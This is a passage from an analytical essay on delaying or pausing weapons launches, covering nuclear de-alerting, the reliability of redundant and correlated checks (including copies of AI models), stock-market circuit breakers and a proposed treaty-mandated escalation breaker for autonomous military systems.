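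A president who believed he could take back a launch might also order one more readily. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested leaders would gamble this way. But he also saw an advantage in making a threat to fire on warning more believable, and a threat becomes more believable partly because leaders seem likelier to carry it out.

Retired submarine commanders disliked the idea because it made the weapon more complicated and possibly less reliable. They disliked coded locks even more, since a lock could stop a captain from firing at all. Frankel searched Air Force and contractor archives and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of the subject. Seven years later, Blair and colleagues wrote that neither American nor Russian missiles could be ordered to destroy themselves after launch.

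### Making missiles slower to launch

De-alerting means taking physical steps to lengthen the time between an order and a launch. In 1997, by Blair and colleagues' count, the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour. Supporters of de-alerting included General George Butler, who commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994.

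The plan Blair and colleagues published relied on ordinary maintenance work. Technicians would pin open a switch in each Minuteman silo to keep the missile's engine from igniting, and a crew would have to enter the silo and remove the pin before anyone could launch. Removing warheads would delay a launch longer, because putting them back would take weeks. Submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to get ready to fire. Russia would be asked to take similar steps, including disabling its truck-mounted launchers so that crews needed at least a few hours to restore them. Satellites and the inspectors already working under arms treaties could check most of this.

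Such a delay was already normal for part of the American force. About half the missile submarines at sea were travelling to their stations, and their crews needed around 18 hours to reach full alert.

Critics feared a race to re-alert. In a crisis, each side might start restoring its weapons, see the other doing the same and conclude that it had to finish first. The winner could then attack the other's missiles while they were still disabled. Karas compared the two countries to gunslingers playing poker who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns, but they have time to consider how angry they really are. The delay helps only if neither country can restore its weapons much sooner than the other.

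Karas therefore wanted both sides to need about the same time to re-alert, each to be able to see what the other had done, and the weapons to be no easier to destroy in the meantime. His conditions also covered cost and the effect on arms treaties, and he found no measure that convincingly met them all. Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and kept most of its mobile missiles in garages. If it removed the warheads from submarines in port, it could neither fire their missiles on warning nor save them by sending the submarines to sea in a crisis. The United States would still have its usual number of armed submarines on patrol.

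The US government used the same argument in its 2010 nuclear posture review. It considered keeping fewer land-based missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. It decided against both because an adversary might have a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete. Instead, it promised to give the president as much time as possible to decide.

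Submarines are the best answer to this objection. Under the 1997 plan, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would have stayed hidden at sea, and each warhead could have destroyed the center of a large city. Even if a rival won the race and could destroy missiles in their silos, it would still face those submarines, so the United States would not need to race. Karas accepted this logic for American bombers. Taking them off alert had made them easier to destroy, but nobody seriously doubted that the United States could still retaliate.

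Russia could not give the same answer, because so few of its submarines were at sea. Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States go first by withdrawing the warheads best able to destroy Russian silos and command posts. Russia would then have less to fear from waiting. They believed that this would persuade Moscow to follow and that most of the work could be finished in a year or two.

Submarines also make a delay hard to prove. They can wait because an enemy can't find them, but this also means the enemy can't tell whether they are waiting. Karas thought Russia was unlikely to disable its land-based missiles because of an American statement about submarines. He suggested that the United States could keep its boats out of range and let Russia choose one to surface on demand, which would show roughly where it was without exposing the rest. The checks would be costly and the details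 hard to negotiate, and Russia had no equivalent step to offer.

Supporters of de-alerting often point to 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off alert within weeks. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argues in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) that this is a weak precedent, because most of those weapons were due for elimination anyway and both sides kept powerful missile forces on alert. He would rather keep the ability to launch quickly and reduce the temptation to use it, through missile defences and command links that could survive an attack.

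### Ordering a response that can wait

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a way to wait without disabling any weapons. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) argues that a president who receives an uncertain warning can make two disastrous mistakes, holding back when the attack is real or launching when it isn't. If he can only fire at once or do nothing, reducing the risk of one mistake increases the risk of the other.

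Winnefeld's third choice, which he calls "decide under attack", is an order to retaliate a few hours later. It would go to submarines, airborne bombers and any surviving land-based missiles. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, and the forces would carry it out if warheads landed and killed him. If he survived a real attack, he could change the response as he learned more. The president could still launch immediately if the warning was certain.

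Winnefeld's plan reverses the rule Strategic Air Command once used for its bombers, which turned back if they received no further message. Under his plan, forces that heard nothing more would attack. This arrangement is fail-deadly, but it is not fully automatic because a human order starts it. Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the plan so that they would not expect to escape retaliation by killing the president.

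The plan requires submarines and bombers to survive for hours after an attack, which would probably destroy most land-based missiles. The president's order has to reach the submarines and bombers before the incoming warheads destroy him or his communications. Cancelling the order also requires a working link, but Winnefeld points out that the link should be intact if the attack never happened.

Winnefeld sees one remaining danger. A false warning might lead the president to give the order, and then the president might die with no successor at hand, or the whole command system might fail, before anyone could cancel it. Winnefeld calls the odds of this minuscule, but they may be higher than he suggests because the failures could have a common cause. He mentions that a cyber attack could produce a false warning, and an attacker able to do that might also be able to cut the links needed to cancel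 the order.

Some critics say bombers already offer a response that leaders can recall. Winnefeld answers that bombers make up a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive. Others say his plan removes the need for land-based missiles, since few would be left by the time the order took effect. He would keep these missiles in case the other weapons had a technical fault, and for the rare occasion when a president wanted to fire at once.

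Paul Davis, a former Pentagon official, reached a similar view the same year. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, he suggests planning on the assumption that a response to a surprise attack could wait for many hours (Davis, 2019). Launch under attack would be an option only at times of extreme alert, and even then not the default. Davis opposes further cuts in American strategic weapons and supports modernising them, so not everyone who argues for waiting wants to abolish nuclear weapons.

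According to Davis, the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that the United States could have retaliated massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps with less coordination. He still worried that in an extreme crisis military authorities would tell the president to launch under attack, because nobody could be certain that the command system would keep working. Better communications would have weakened that argument. But Karas found that when military establishments on both sides had to choose between tougher command links and more capable weapons, they tended to choose the weapons.

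### Where states accepted a delay

There is no public sign that the United States has adopted Winnefeld's option. According to Karas, its declared policy in 1998 was not to rely on launching on warning, although an adversary could never be sure that it wouldn't. Ford reports that in 2009 a US Strategic Command spokesman confirmed that much of the land-based force could still be launched before incoming warheads landed.

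*We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too* (Wright, 2017) reported that both the United States and Russia kept about 900 weapons ready to launch within minutes. Even if that means 900 each, the total had fallen by more than half since 1997, but both countries still kept weapons ready for rapid launch. More recent American material concerns the quality of warnings. *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, July 2026) summarises Strategic Command's procedures for avoiding and managing errors in missile warning, and suggests that nuclear states should share such procedures as a minimum starting point.

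Russia had more reason than the United States to launch early. Its defence ministry was seriously studying de-alerting in 1997, according to Blair and colleagues, but its generals feared that only tens of missiles would be left to respond after a full American attack. The two countries had found it much easier to agree in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other. They gave up almost nothing by doing so, because crews could reload the targets within seconds.

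Karas also looked at the smaller nuclear powers as they stood in 1998. Britain and France kept one or two submarines at sea and probably didn't rely on launching on warning. He found no reliable evidence that China could launch that quickly. India and Pakistan had not admitted to assembling any weapons, and kept the locations of the parts secret to protect them. He did not assess Israel's forces and treated a North Korean arsenal as a future possibility. North Korea has since built one, and China, India and Pakistan have enlarged theirs, so his findings are a poor guide to how quickly any of them could launch today.

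These cases suggest that states accept a delay when their forces can survive it, as with British and French submarines. They resist delays or abort mechanisms that an enemy could trigger or exploit, as with the refusal to install destruct devices. American submarines are harder to explain. They were the weapons best able to wait, yet in the 1980s planners prepared their missiles for launch under attack as well, according to War on the Rocks.

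Part of the explanation may be what planners wanted the weapons to do. Blair and colleagues wrote that each side expected to strike back at the full range of the other's military targets, including its remaining nuclear weapons. After a delay of several hours, a missile may have left its silo, though a city would still be there. Waiting therefore does little harm only if the force survives and its task can also wait. A Patriot battery could come through a two-minute pause undamaged but fail to protect its troops from a rocket with a 90-second flight.

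An enemy might also find an automatic pause easier to trigger than a destruct device. The Soviet Union would have had to steal or guess a secret code to misuse Frankel's system, and the American services still considered the risk too great. A circuit breaker that trips when fighting suddenly intensifies requires no code, so an enemy can trigger it simply by attacking.

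## Does making one failure rarer always make the other more likely?

Making one failure rarer does not always make the other more likely. Winnefeld's president faces a strict trade-off because he has one doubtful warning and must either act on it or ignore it. A command system with better information, or with several checks that fail for different reasons, can make both failures rarer.

Before a weapon fires, an order may have to pass a check, such as an officer comparing codes or a program testing whether a target is plausible. For any such check, let q be the chance that it passes a genuine order and r the chance that it passes a false one. A perfect check would have q = 1, which satisfies "always", and r = 0, which satisfies "never".

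An automatic pause is this kind of check on the actions of autonomous forces. A false trip occurs with probability 1 − q and a missed trip with probability r.

### Moving the threshold

Many checks reduce the evidence that an order is genuine to a score and compare it with a threshold. Genuine orders tend to score high and false ones low, but the groups overlap because a garbled genuine order can score lower than a good forgery. Raising the threshold therefore stops more orders of both kinds, while lowering it lets more of both through.

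Suppose that each group's scores form a bell curve and that a threshold midway between the peaks gives q = 0.99 and r = 0.01. If the designer raises the threshold by half a standard deviation (a measure of the scores' spread), false passes fall from 1 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, but the share of genuine orders blocked rises from 1 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

A better sensor moves the peaks apart. If it adds one standard deviation to the distance between them and the threshold stays midway, both errors fall to about 0.24 per cent. The designer still has to choose a threshold, but for any given rate of one error, the rate of the other is now lower. Strategic Air Command made this kind of improvement after June 1980, when it ordered a comparison with direct sensor data.

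### Two checks or three

Designers can also combine checks. Suppose, again for illustration, that each check has q = 0.99 and r = 0.01, and that the checks err independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

If an order must pass two checks, as under the two-person rule, a genuine order gets through with probability q², or 98.01 per cent, and a false one with probability r², or 0.01 per cent. Compared with a single check, the system lets through a hundredth as many false orders but blocks about twice as many genuine ones.

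If passing either check is enough, the results reverse. Genuine orders fail only when both checks wrongly block them, so 99.99 per cent get through. False orders have two chances to get through, and 1.99 per cent do.

With three checks and a rule that any two must pass the order, a genuine order succeeds if all three pass it (probability q³) or exactly two do (probability 3q²(1 − q)). Adding these gives:

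P(genuine order passes) = 3q² − 2q³ ≈ 99.97 per cent

The same formula with r in place of q gives a failure rate of 0.03 per cent for false orders. A two-of-three rule therefore makes both failures rarer than a single check does.

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives a general rule. A system that acts when at least k of its n sensors signal a threat can still act with n − k of them dead, and it will not act falsely unless k of them raise a false alarm together. It therefore tolerates n − k dead sensors and k − 1 false alarms, which add up to n − 1 faults. Each extra sensor lets the system tolerate one more fault, and the designer chooses which kind. A system with two sensors can tolerate only one fault, so it must favour either "always" or "never". Tolerating one fault of each kind takes at least three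 sensors.

Nuclear reactors use this kind of voting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, describes a design in which four instruments measure the same pressure, each with its own wiring and power supply. The reactor shuts down when two of the four read too high, so one faulty instrument can neither trigger a shutdown by itself nor prevent a needed one. Two separate sets of logic circuits receive the readings, and either can cut the power that holds up the control rods, which then fall into the core. Voting limits false shutdowns, and allowing either set of circuits to act limits missed ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on reactor controls describes voting as a common way to balance the two.

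Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, which gives reactor designers an advantage over the designer of a military pause. The main international standard for industrial safety systems classes a false trip as a "safe failure". Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a false trip can itself cause an accident, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. A military pause during a real attack is dangerous in a similar way.

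Fail-safe design adds to the problem. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) notes that with such a design, a failed part or a power cut may interrupt normal operation needlessly. Jamming would likewise interrupt a fail-safe drone's operation.

### When the checks share a weakness

The two-of-three figures depend on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each check's false passes come from a cause that fools all of them at once, such as a forged signal on a feed that they all use. Each check still passes 1 per cent of false orders, but 0.1 points of that now come from the shared cause and 0.9 points from separate ones. The two-of-three error becomes:

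0.001 + (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

That is four times the earlier figure, and about four-fifths of it comes from the shared cause. Adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Genuine orders passed, independent checks | False orders passed, independent checks | False orders passed, a tenth from a shared cause |
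|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Either of two | 99.99% | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Two of three | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The strictest rule, which requires both of two checks to approve an order, loses most of its advantage when the checks share a weakness. With independent checks, it let through a third as many false orders as a rule requiring two of three. With a shared weakness, it lets through almost as many, but it still blocks far more genuine orders.

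The shared fraction of failures, which engineers call the beta-factor, can be higher than a tenth. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated it from some 12,000 maintenance records at six oil and gas installations. The report suggested values between 11 and 20 per cent for different kinds of equipment, including 15 per cent for gas and fire detectors, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. The results varied a good deal, and some installations had no shared failures in certain kinds of equipment. With a beta-factor of 20 per cent, the two-of-three error in the example would be about 0.22 per cent.

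Shared causes produce false trips as well as missed ones. Lundteigen and Rausand give an approximate formula for how often faulty sensors will falsely trip a two-of-three system:

false-trip rate ≈ 6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × T + βλ

Here λ is the rate at which each sensor raises false alarms, T is the time needed to repair it, and β is the shared fraction. For example, if each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, repairs take eight hours, and β is a tenth, two unrelated false alarms would overlap less than once in 20,000 years, but the shared cause would trip the system about once a century. The right β for false alarms may differ from the one for missed alarms, because a fault can cause one without the other. For example, a stuck valve will fail to close when it should, but it won't close by itself.

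American reactors give the best evidence of how much shared causes of failure matter in a carefully built system. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* used operating records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the automatic shutdown would fail about once in 45,000 demands. Shared causes made up about 95 per cent of that risk. Almost half of it came from a single pair of circuit cards, one in each of two supposedly separate sets of circuits. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, though staff found the fault before the reactor restarted. For reactors from another maker, Combustion Engineering, the NRC (1998) attributed about 99 per cent of the risk to shared causes.

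A human operator who could also order the shutdown cut the Westinghouse failure risk by about 75 per cent, mainly because the manual signal bypassed those cards. The reduction in the Combustion Engineering reactors ranged from 13 to 78 per cent, depending on the design. A person therefore reduces the risk most when he can bypass whatever has failed. An officer who approves a drone's targets from the same screen and the same sensor feed as the software shares many of its weaknesses.

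The IAEA suggests that designers should not normally claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, even for a system built to the highest standards. In theory, if an order had to pass three independent checks that each wrongly approved 1 per cent of false orders, one false order in a million would get through. The IAEA would want special justification for such a claim. Its limit also excludes cyber attacks, which a military designer would have to consider.

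### Copies of one AI model

The checks on an autonomous force operating at machine speed would mostly be software. If a designer ran three copies of one AI model on the same sensor feed, the copies would usually make the same mistakes, and the error in the example would rise back towards 1 per cent. Studies of large language models suggest that using models from different companies helps much less than one might expect.

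Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best available models may also mean choosing ones that make the same mistakes.

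Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. If k models have an average error correlation of φ (0 if their mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Since the formula levels off at 1/φ, adding any number of similar models would raise this to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion for any panel whose members' errors remain positively correlated. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous,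 they were right about 91 per cent of the time, so a commander who took unanimity as near-certainty would be badly misled.

Some of this correlation may come from the questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But the pattern also appears where answers are easier to verify. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

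Forecasting is closer to what a warning system does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5.

None of these experiments tested targeting software or battlefield sensors, and several used models that newer ones have since replaced. Classifiers trained on radar tracks might share fewer errors, or more if their makers bought the same training data. The experiments do show that models from different companies can't be assumed to make different errors. Kim and colleagues found two such models, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.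 The IAEA similarly warns that two manufacturers of reactor equipment may use the same processor or license the same operating system.

The IAEA's guidance recommends considering more than one kind of diversity, such as different measurements, technologies and design teams. For a military breaker, that could mean pairing an AI model with a simple counter of shots fired, which would miss a great deal but would be hard to fool in the same way as the model. Even for reactors, countries' rules differ and the IAEA reports no consensus on how much diversity is enough.

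### Most trips will be false

The rarity of real attacks, which made a small error rate costly for the Patriots in 2003, would matter even more for a breaker. Suppose, for illustration, that it tests for runaway escalation once a minute and that each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false trip. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the breaker would trip falsely about 5.3 times a year. Suppose also that a real runaway comes once in ten years and that the breaker catches 95 per cent of them, giving 0.095 correct trips a year. The share of trips that are real is:

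0.095 / (0.095 + 5.256) ≈ 1.8 per cent

That is one real trip for every 55 false ones. The officers who reset the breaker would soon come to assume that every trip was false, and might restore authority out of habit during a real one. Lundteigen and Rausand list this loss of confidence among the harms of false trips in industry. They also warn that restarting equipment after a false trip can be dangerous.

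A two-of-three vote would reduce false trips, but by less if the checks share a weakness. If a tenth of the false alarms had a shared cause, false trips would fall to about one every two years. About 15 per cent of trips would then be real, if the breaker still caught 95 per cent of runaways. With fully independent checks, false trips would almost disappear.

At ten minutes each, the pauses caused by false trips in the original example add up to about 53 minutes a year, or one minute in 10,000. That small total doesn't protect against an enemy who can set off a pause, or quickly learn that one has begun, and strike within the ten minutes. A designer therefore has to consider who can cause a trip and who can detect it, as well as how often trips will occur.

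### Whether a pause is worth its cost

A low share of real trips does not make pausing a mistake. That also depends on what each error would cost. Let A be the loss from pausing during a real attack, and E the loss from escalating by mistake. Let p be the chance that the trip reflects an error, meaning that the force is escalating by mistake, and suppose for now that the only other possibility is a real attack. Then:

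expected loss from pausing = (1 − p) × A

expected loss from carrying on = p × E

Pausing is better when p × E is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

pause if p > A / (A + E)

For drones patrolling a tense border between two nuclear powers, a short pause might lose a few aircraft, but a mistaken attack could start a war. With illustrative values of A = 1 and E = 50, the break-even chance of error is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so the drones should pause even if the trip is very probably a response to a real attack. For a warship under missile attack far from any other traffic, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor, but a pause could sink the ship. With A = 2 and E = 1, the ship should pause only if the chance of error is above 67 per cent.

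In this rule, p is the share of runaways among the trips that happen during either a runaway or a real attack. The 1.8 per cent from the last example can't be used for p, because most of the other trips in that example happened when nobody was attacking and nothing was wrong, so pausing did very little harm. If real attacks also tripped the breaker once a century, p would be about 90 per cent, and even the warship should pause. If they tripped it every other year, as they might in a long war, p would fall to about 16 per cent, and the border drones should still pause but the warship should not.

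Nobody can measure A and E precisely, especially when E includes a possible nuclear war. But the rule depends only on their ratio, and a rough estimate is often enough when one loss is far larger than the other. If the true value of E in the border case were 25 rather than 50, the break-even point would rise only from 2 to about 4 per cent. Precision matters more when the losses are similar. If A and E are equal, halving E raises the break-even point from 50 to 67 per cent.

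The harder quantity to estimate is p, because it changes with events. The false warning of November 1979 would have justified a lower p in a crisis than it did when relations with Moscow were calm. A breaker with a fixed threshold can't account for this unless its designers build in an adjustment or commanders reset the threshold as tension rises. The rule also covers only a single pause, but a government deciding whether to install the breaker must consider how often each kind of trip would occur in a year.

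If an enemy exploits pauses, more trips will coincide with real attacks, which also lowers p, possibly below the break-even point. Designers can respond by reducing A, for example by letting units keep shooting down incoming missiles during a pause. The enemy would then gain less from causing a pause, and pausing would remain the better choice at a lower p.

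## What would an automatic pause in autonomous forces have to do?

An automatic pause in autonomous forces would have to recognise runaway escalation, stop the activities that feed it and later let the force fight again. Stock exchanges already do something similar when prices collapse, and the best-developed military proposal is modelled on what they do.

### How exchanges stop trading

On 6 May 2010 American share prices had been falling all day on bad news about European debt. Shortly after 2.30 p.m. they fell more than 5 per cent further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote that this flash crash had no single culprit. But the market was already short of buyers when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. In their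 final report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators concluded that a large automated sale can cause extreme price swings in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price.

Many investors also leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two main American market regulators, the futures exchange guarded against this by having its computers check whether carrying out the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price more than six points in either direction. At 2:45:28 p.m. it would have, so the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

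During those seconds traders could still submit orders to buy. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. The price did rebound afterwards, but that alone doesn't prove the pause caused it. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, from the futures industry's trade body, adds that far fewer orders were waiting in the market after the pause than before. The pause also didn't cover individual shares. Between 2.50 and 2.55 some sellers were still trading against placeholder bids that brokers had never expected anyone to accept, and some shares sold for a penny.

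If only one army paused, the fighting would continue wherever its rival's machines were still active. The New York Stock Exchange may have faced a similar problem when it used its own mechanism to slow trading in shares whose prices moved too sharply. Some people told the regulators that this made matters worse, because sellers sent their orders to other exchanges where trading continued at full speed. Others thought it had helped by giving buyers time to arrive. The preliminary report did not conclude which view was right.

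American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987 and added halts for single shares after 2010. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the current rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. For a single share, the exchange forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

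Unless the market has fallen 20 per cent, trading resumes after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has found out what went wrong. An exchange can take this risk because a second collapse would trip the breaker again, but a second burst of automated fire could start a war.

### Rushing to beat the halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker for stocks on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped that afternoon, at about 1.13 p.m., and prices plunged again as soon as trading resumed (CFA Institute, *China’s Circuit Breaker*, 2016). Three days later, the first halt came at 9.42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. The market had closed for the day by about 10 a.m. (Shine, *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge*, 2016). China suspended the breaker the same day (Fortune,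 *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*).

One possible cause is the magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it starts, and their sales trigger it. Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded that the Chinese halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and increased volatility. Researchers still disagree about how much the magnet effect contributed, since prices might have fallen just as far without a breaker.

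Exchanges can also use a price limit, which lets trading continue but forbids sales below a set price. The simulation study *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that limits and halts held prices up about equally well when both used the same price range and time window. Halts did better in some other settings, but the study limited that finding to falls that began with mistaken orders in individual shares. It cited earlier research on traders rushing to sell when a halt covers a whole index.

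Military commanders could have a stronger reason to rush than traders did, because they risk losing missiles frozen on their launchers rather than money. A commander who sees the breaker about to trip may fire his missiles first, and that salvo may then trip it. Designers could reduce this temptation by leaving units enough freedom during a pause that commanders would gain little by acting before it. They could also avoid placing a harsher threshold just beyond a milder one. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, whereas the first two American ones are six apart. Keeping the threshold secret would help too, but two rivals could hardly agree on a threshold that neither would reveal.

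### A treaty-mandated breaker

*Preventing a flash war* (2025), published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes copying the exchanges. It is by Kyle Brown, a US Army battalion commander, Julian Gould, a mathematician who used to work in investment, and Jesse Hamilton, a former artilleryman and bond trader who teaches military ethics at Oxford. They argue that keeping a human in charge of each decision won't prevent a flash war. If software reports Russian tanks entering the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, commanders may have only minutes to respond and no time to verify the report, so they will probably do what the software recommends. They add that human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling as well.

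Software built to maximise the chance of winning may choose escalation as the best immediate move. Brown, Gould and Hamilton compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. They therefore want a mechanism that restrains both sides at once. It would need an "escalation metric", a number calculated from factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require every military AI system, including those that only advise commanders, to contain a breaker based on this metric. If the number rose too fast, all of these systems would temporarily pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance and target-finding would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

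Brown, Gould and Hamilton raise two difficulties themselves. War has no equivalent of a financial exchange that can halt both sides. An aggressor could also take what it wants while staying below the threshold for a pause, so that the defender's response would set off the pause instead. They suggest a metric that also counts subtler forms of aggression, and rules that let a defender respond in proportion. Even if the pause leads to some early defeats for the defender, they think that is better than letting a skirmish turn into a larger war.

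The treaty is meant to make up for the lack of an exchange, but would do so only partly. Each side would calculate the metric from its own sensors and would have to estimate the enemy's numbers. Two honest governments could get different results, so one side's forces could pause while the other's did not. A neutral body could calculate one figure for both, but both governments would have to trust it with live information about their forces.

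The answer to the second difficulty also has drawbacks. A metric that counts subtler aggression will also count more harmless activity, causing more false trips. If defenders may respond in proportion, their machines can keep an exchange going within the rules. And an early defeat that a large power could easily accept may be fatal for a small one. The essay mentions Chinese paratroopers on their way to Taiwan, where losing the first day could decide the war.

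### Choosing the trigger

Brown, Gould and Hamilton list inputs for their metric that change over hours or days. Two drone swarms could destroy each other in a few minutes without any new troops, fronts or types of weapon. To catch a flash war, a breaker would need a faster measure, such as the number of shots exchanged in the past ten seconds compared with the past five minutes. The single-share rule similarly compares the current price with a recent average.

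A pause that triggers quickly and at a low threshold would disarm defenders in a surprise attack, which also begins with a burst of fire. The amount of activity can also be misleading. The final report on the flash crash warned that heavy trading does not always mean there are plenty of buyers. Similarly, a high count of shots might come from one side firing at decoys.

The trigger for a pause could depend less on the enemy if it used a forecast like the futures exchange's. The exchange knew which stop-loss orders were waiting, so it could calculate their effect in advance. A commander knows the rules his own machines follow, though not the enemy's. Software could work out how many shots his units would fire over the next minute if the current exchange of fire continued, and pause them if the total exceeded what he had approved. This would stop an escalation earlier than counting shots already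 fired. But it would also stop a large response he wanted, unless he had approved a high enough limit in advance.

Faults in a force's own equipment could also trigger the pause. An air-defence battery could automatically restrict itself when it loses its data link or its system for recognising friendly aircraft fails. The battery can test for these faults without judging the enemy's intentions. But an enemy who can cause a fault can also trigger the pause, which weakens the "always" side of the dilemma, and jamming a data link may be easier than staging a convincing attack.

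### Which activities to stop

Air defence forces already have a manual version of this choice. In American and NATO doctrine, commanders set one of three standing rules. Under weapons free, a crew may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order. Other orders apply at particular moments. Cease fire tells crews to stop shooting at a target but keep tracking it, and missiles already in the air may continue. Hold fire, an emergency order, also requires crews to stop those missiles from hitting if they can.

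An automatic breaker could use the same steps. Moving from free to tight would still let units fight enemies they could identify, so it would compromise the "always" requirement less than a full stop would. Moving to hold would prevent more mistakes but leave units unable to protect one another without a new order. An automatic equivalent of hold fire would prevent the most harm, but it would need a way to turn back or destroy weapons in flight. An enemy might learn to use that mechanism, as American commanders feared with Frankel's destruct signal.

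A partial restriction may be enough to stop some escalation, even if only one side adopts it. Suppose that side A's machines answer each incoming shot with *a* shots of their own, and side B's machines answer with *b*. Each full round of replies then multiplies the firing by *a* × *b*:

shots from B after n rounds = (a × b)ⁿ, starting from one stray shot

If both sides answer every shot with two, *a* × *b* is 4, and at four seconds a round, B is firing 1,024 shots by the fifth round, 20 seconds in. If A's breaker limits A to two shots for every five incoming, *a* drops to 0.4 and the product to 0.8, so the exchange dies out even though B has changed nothing.

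The calculation works only if B's machines are merely reacting. If B is attacking on purpose, its fire won't fall when A's does, and A will have given up four-fifths of its replies for nothing. A's breaker can't distinguish these cases when it trips, but it could monitor B's fire during the pause. If that fire didn't fall after a few rounds, that would be evidence of a deliberate attack and a reason to end the pause early.

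Brown, Gould and Hamilton would stop only offensive action, but many actions are hard to classify. Shooting down a drone that is diving at a ship is defensive. Destroying the truck that launched it might be offensive, since the truck may be on the enemy's territory, or defensive, since it may have more drones to launch. Allowing the strike on the truck protects the ship better but lets the exchange spread. Similarly, a force that keeps tracking targets can fight again the moment the pause ends, which helps with the "always" side of the dilemma, but an enemy may mistake its radar tracking for preparations to attack.

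### What self-defence allowed in 2003

Almost any military pause would have to let units defend themselves, because otherwise an enemy could destroy them while they waited. But a pause with that exception would not have stopped the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in the 2003 Iraq war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the system, Patriot batteries had no assigned job against aircraft in that war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. The battery fired on the Tornado under that self-defence rule.

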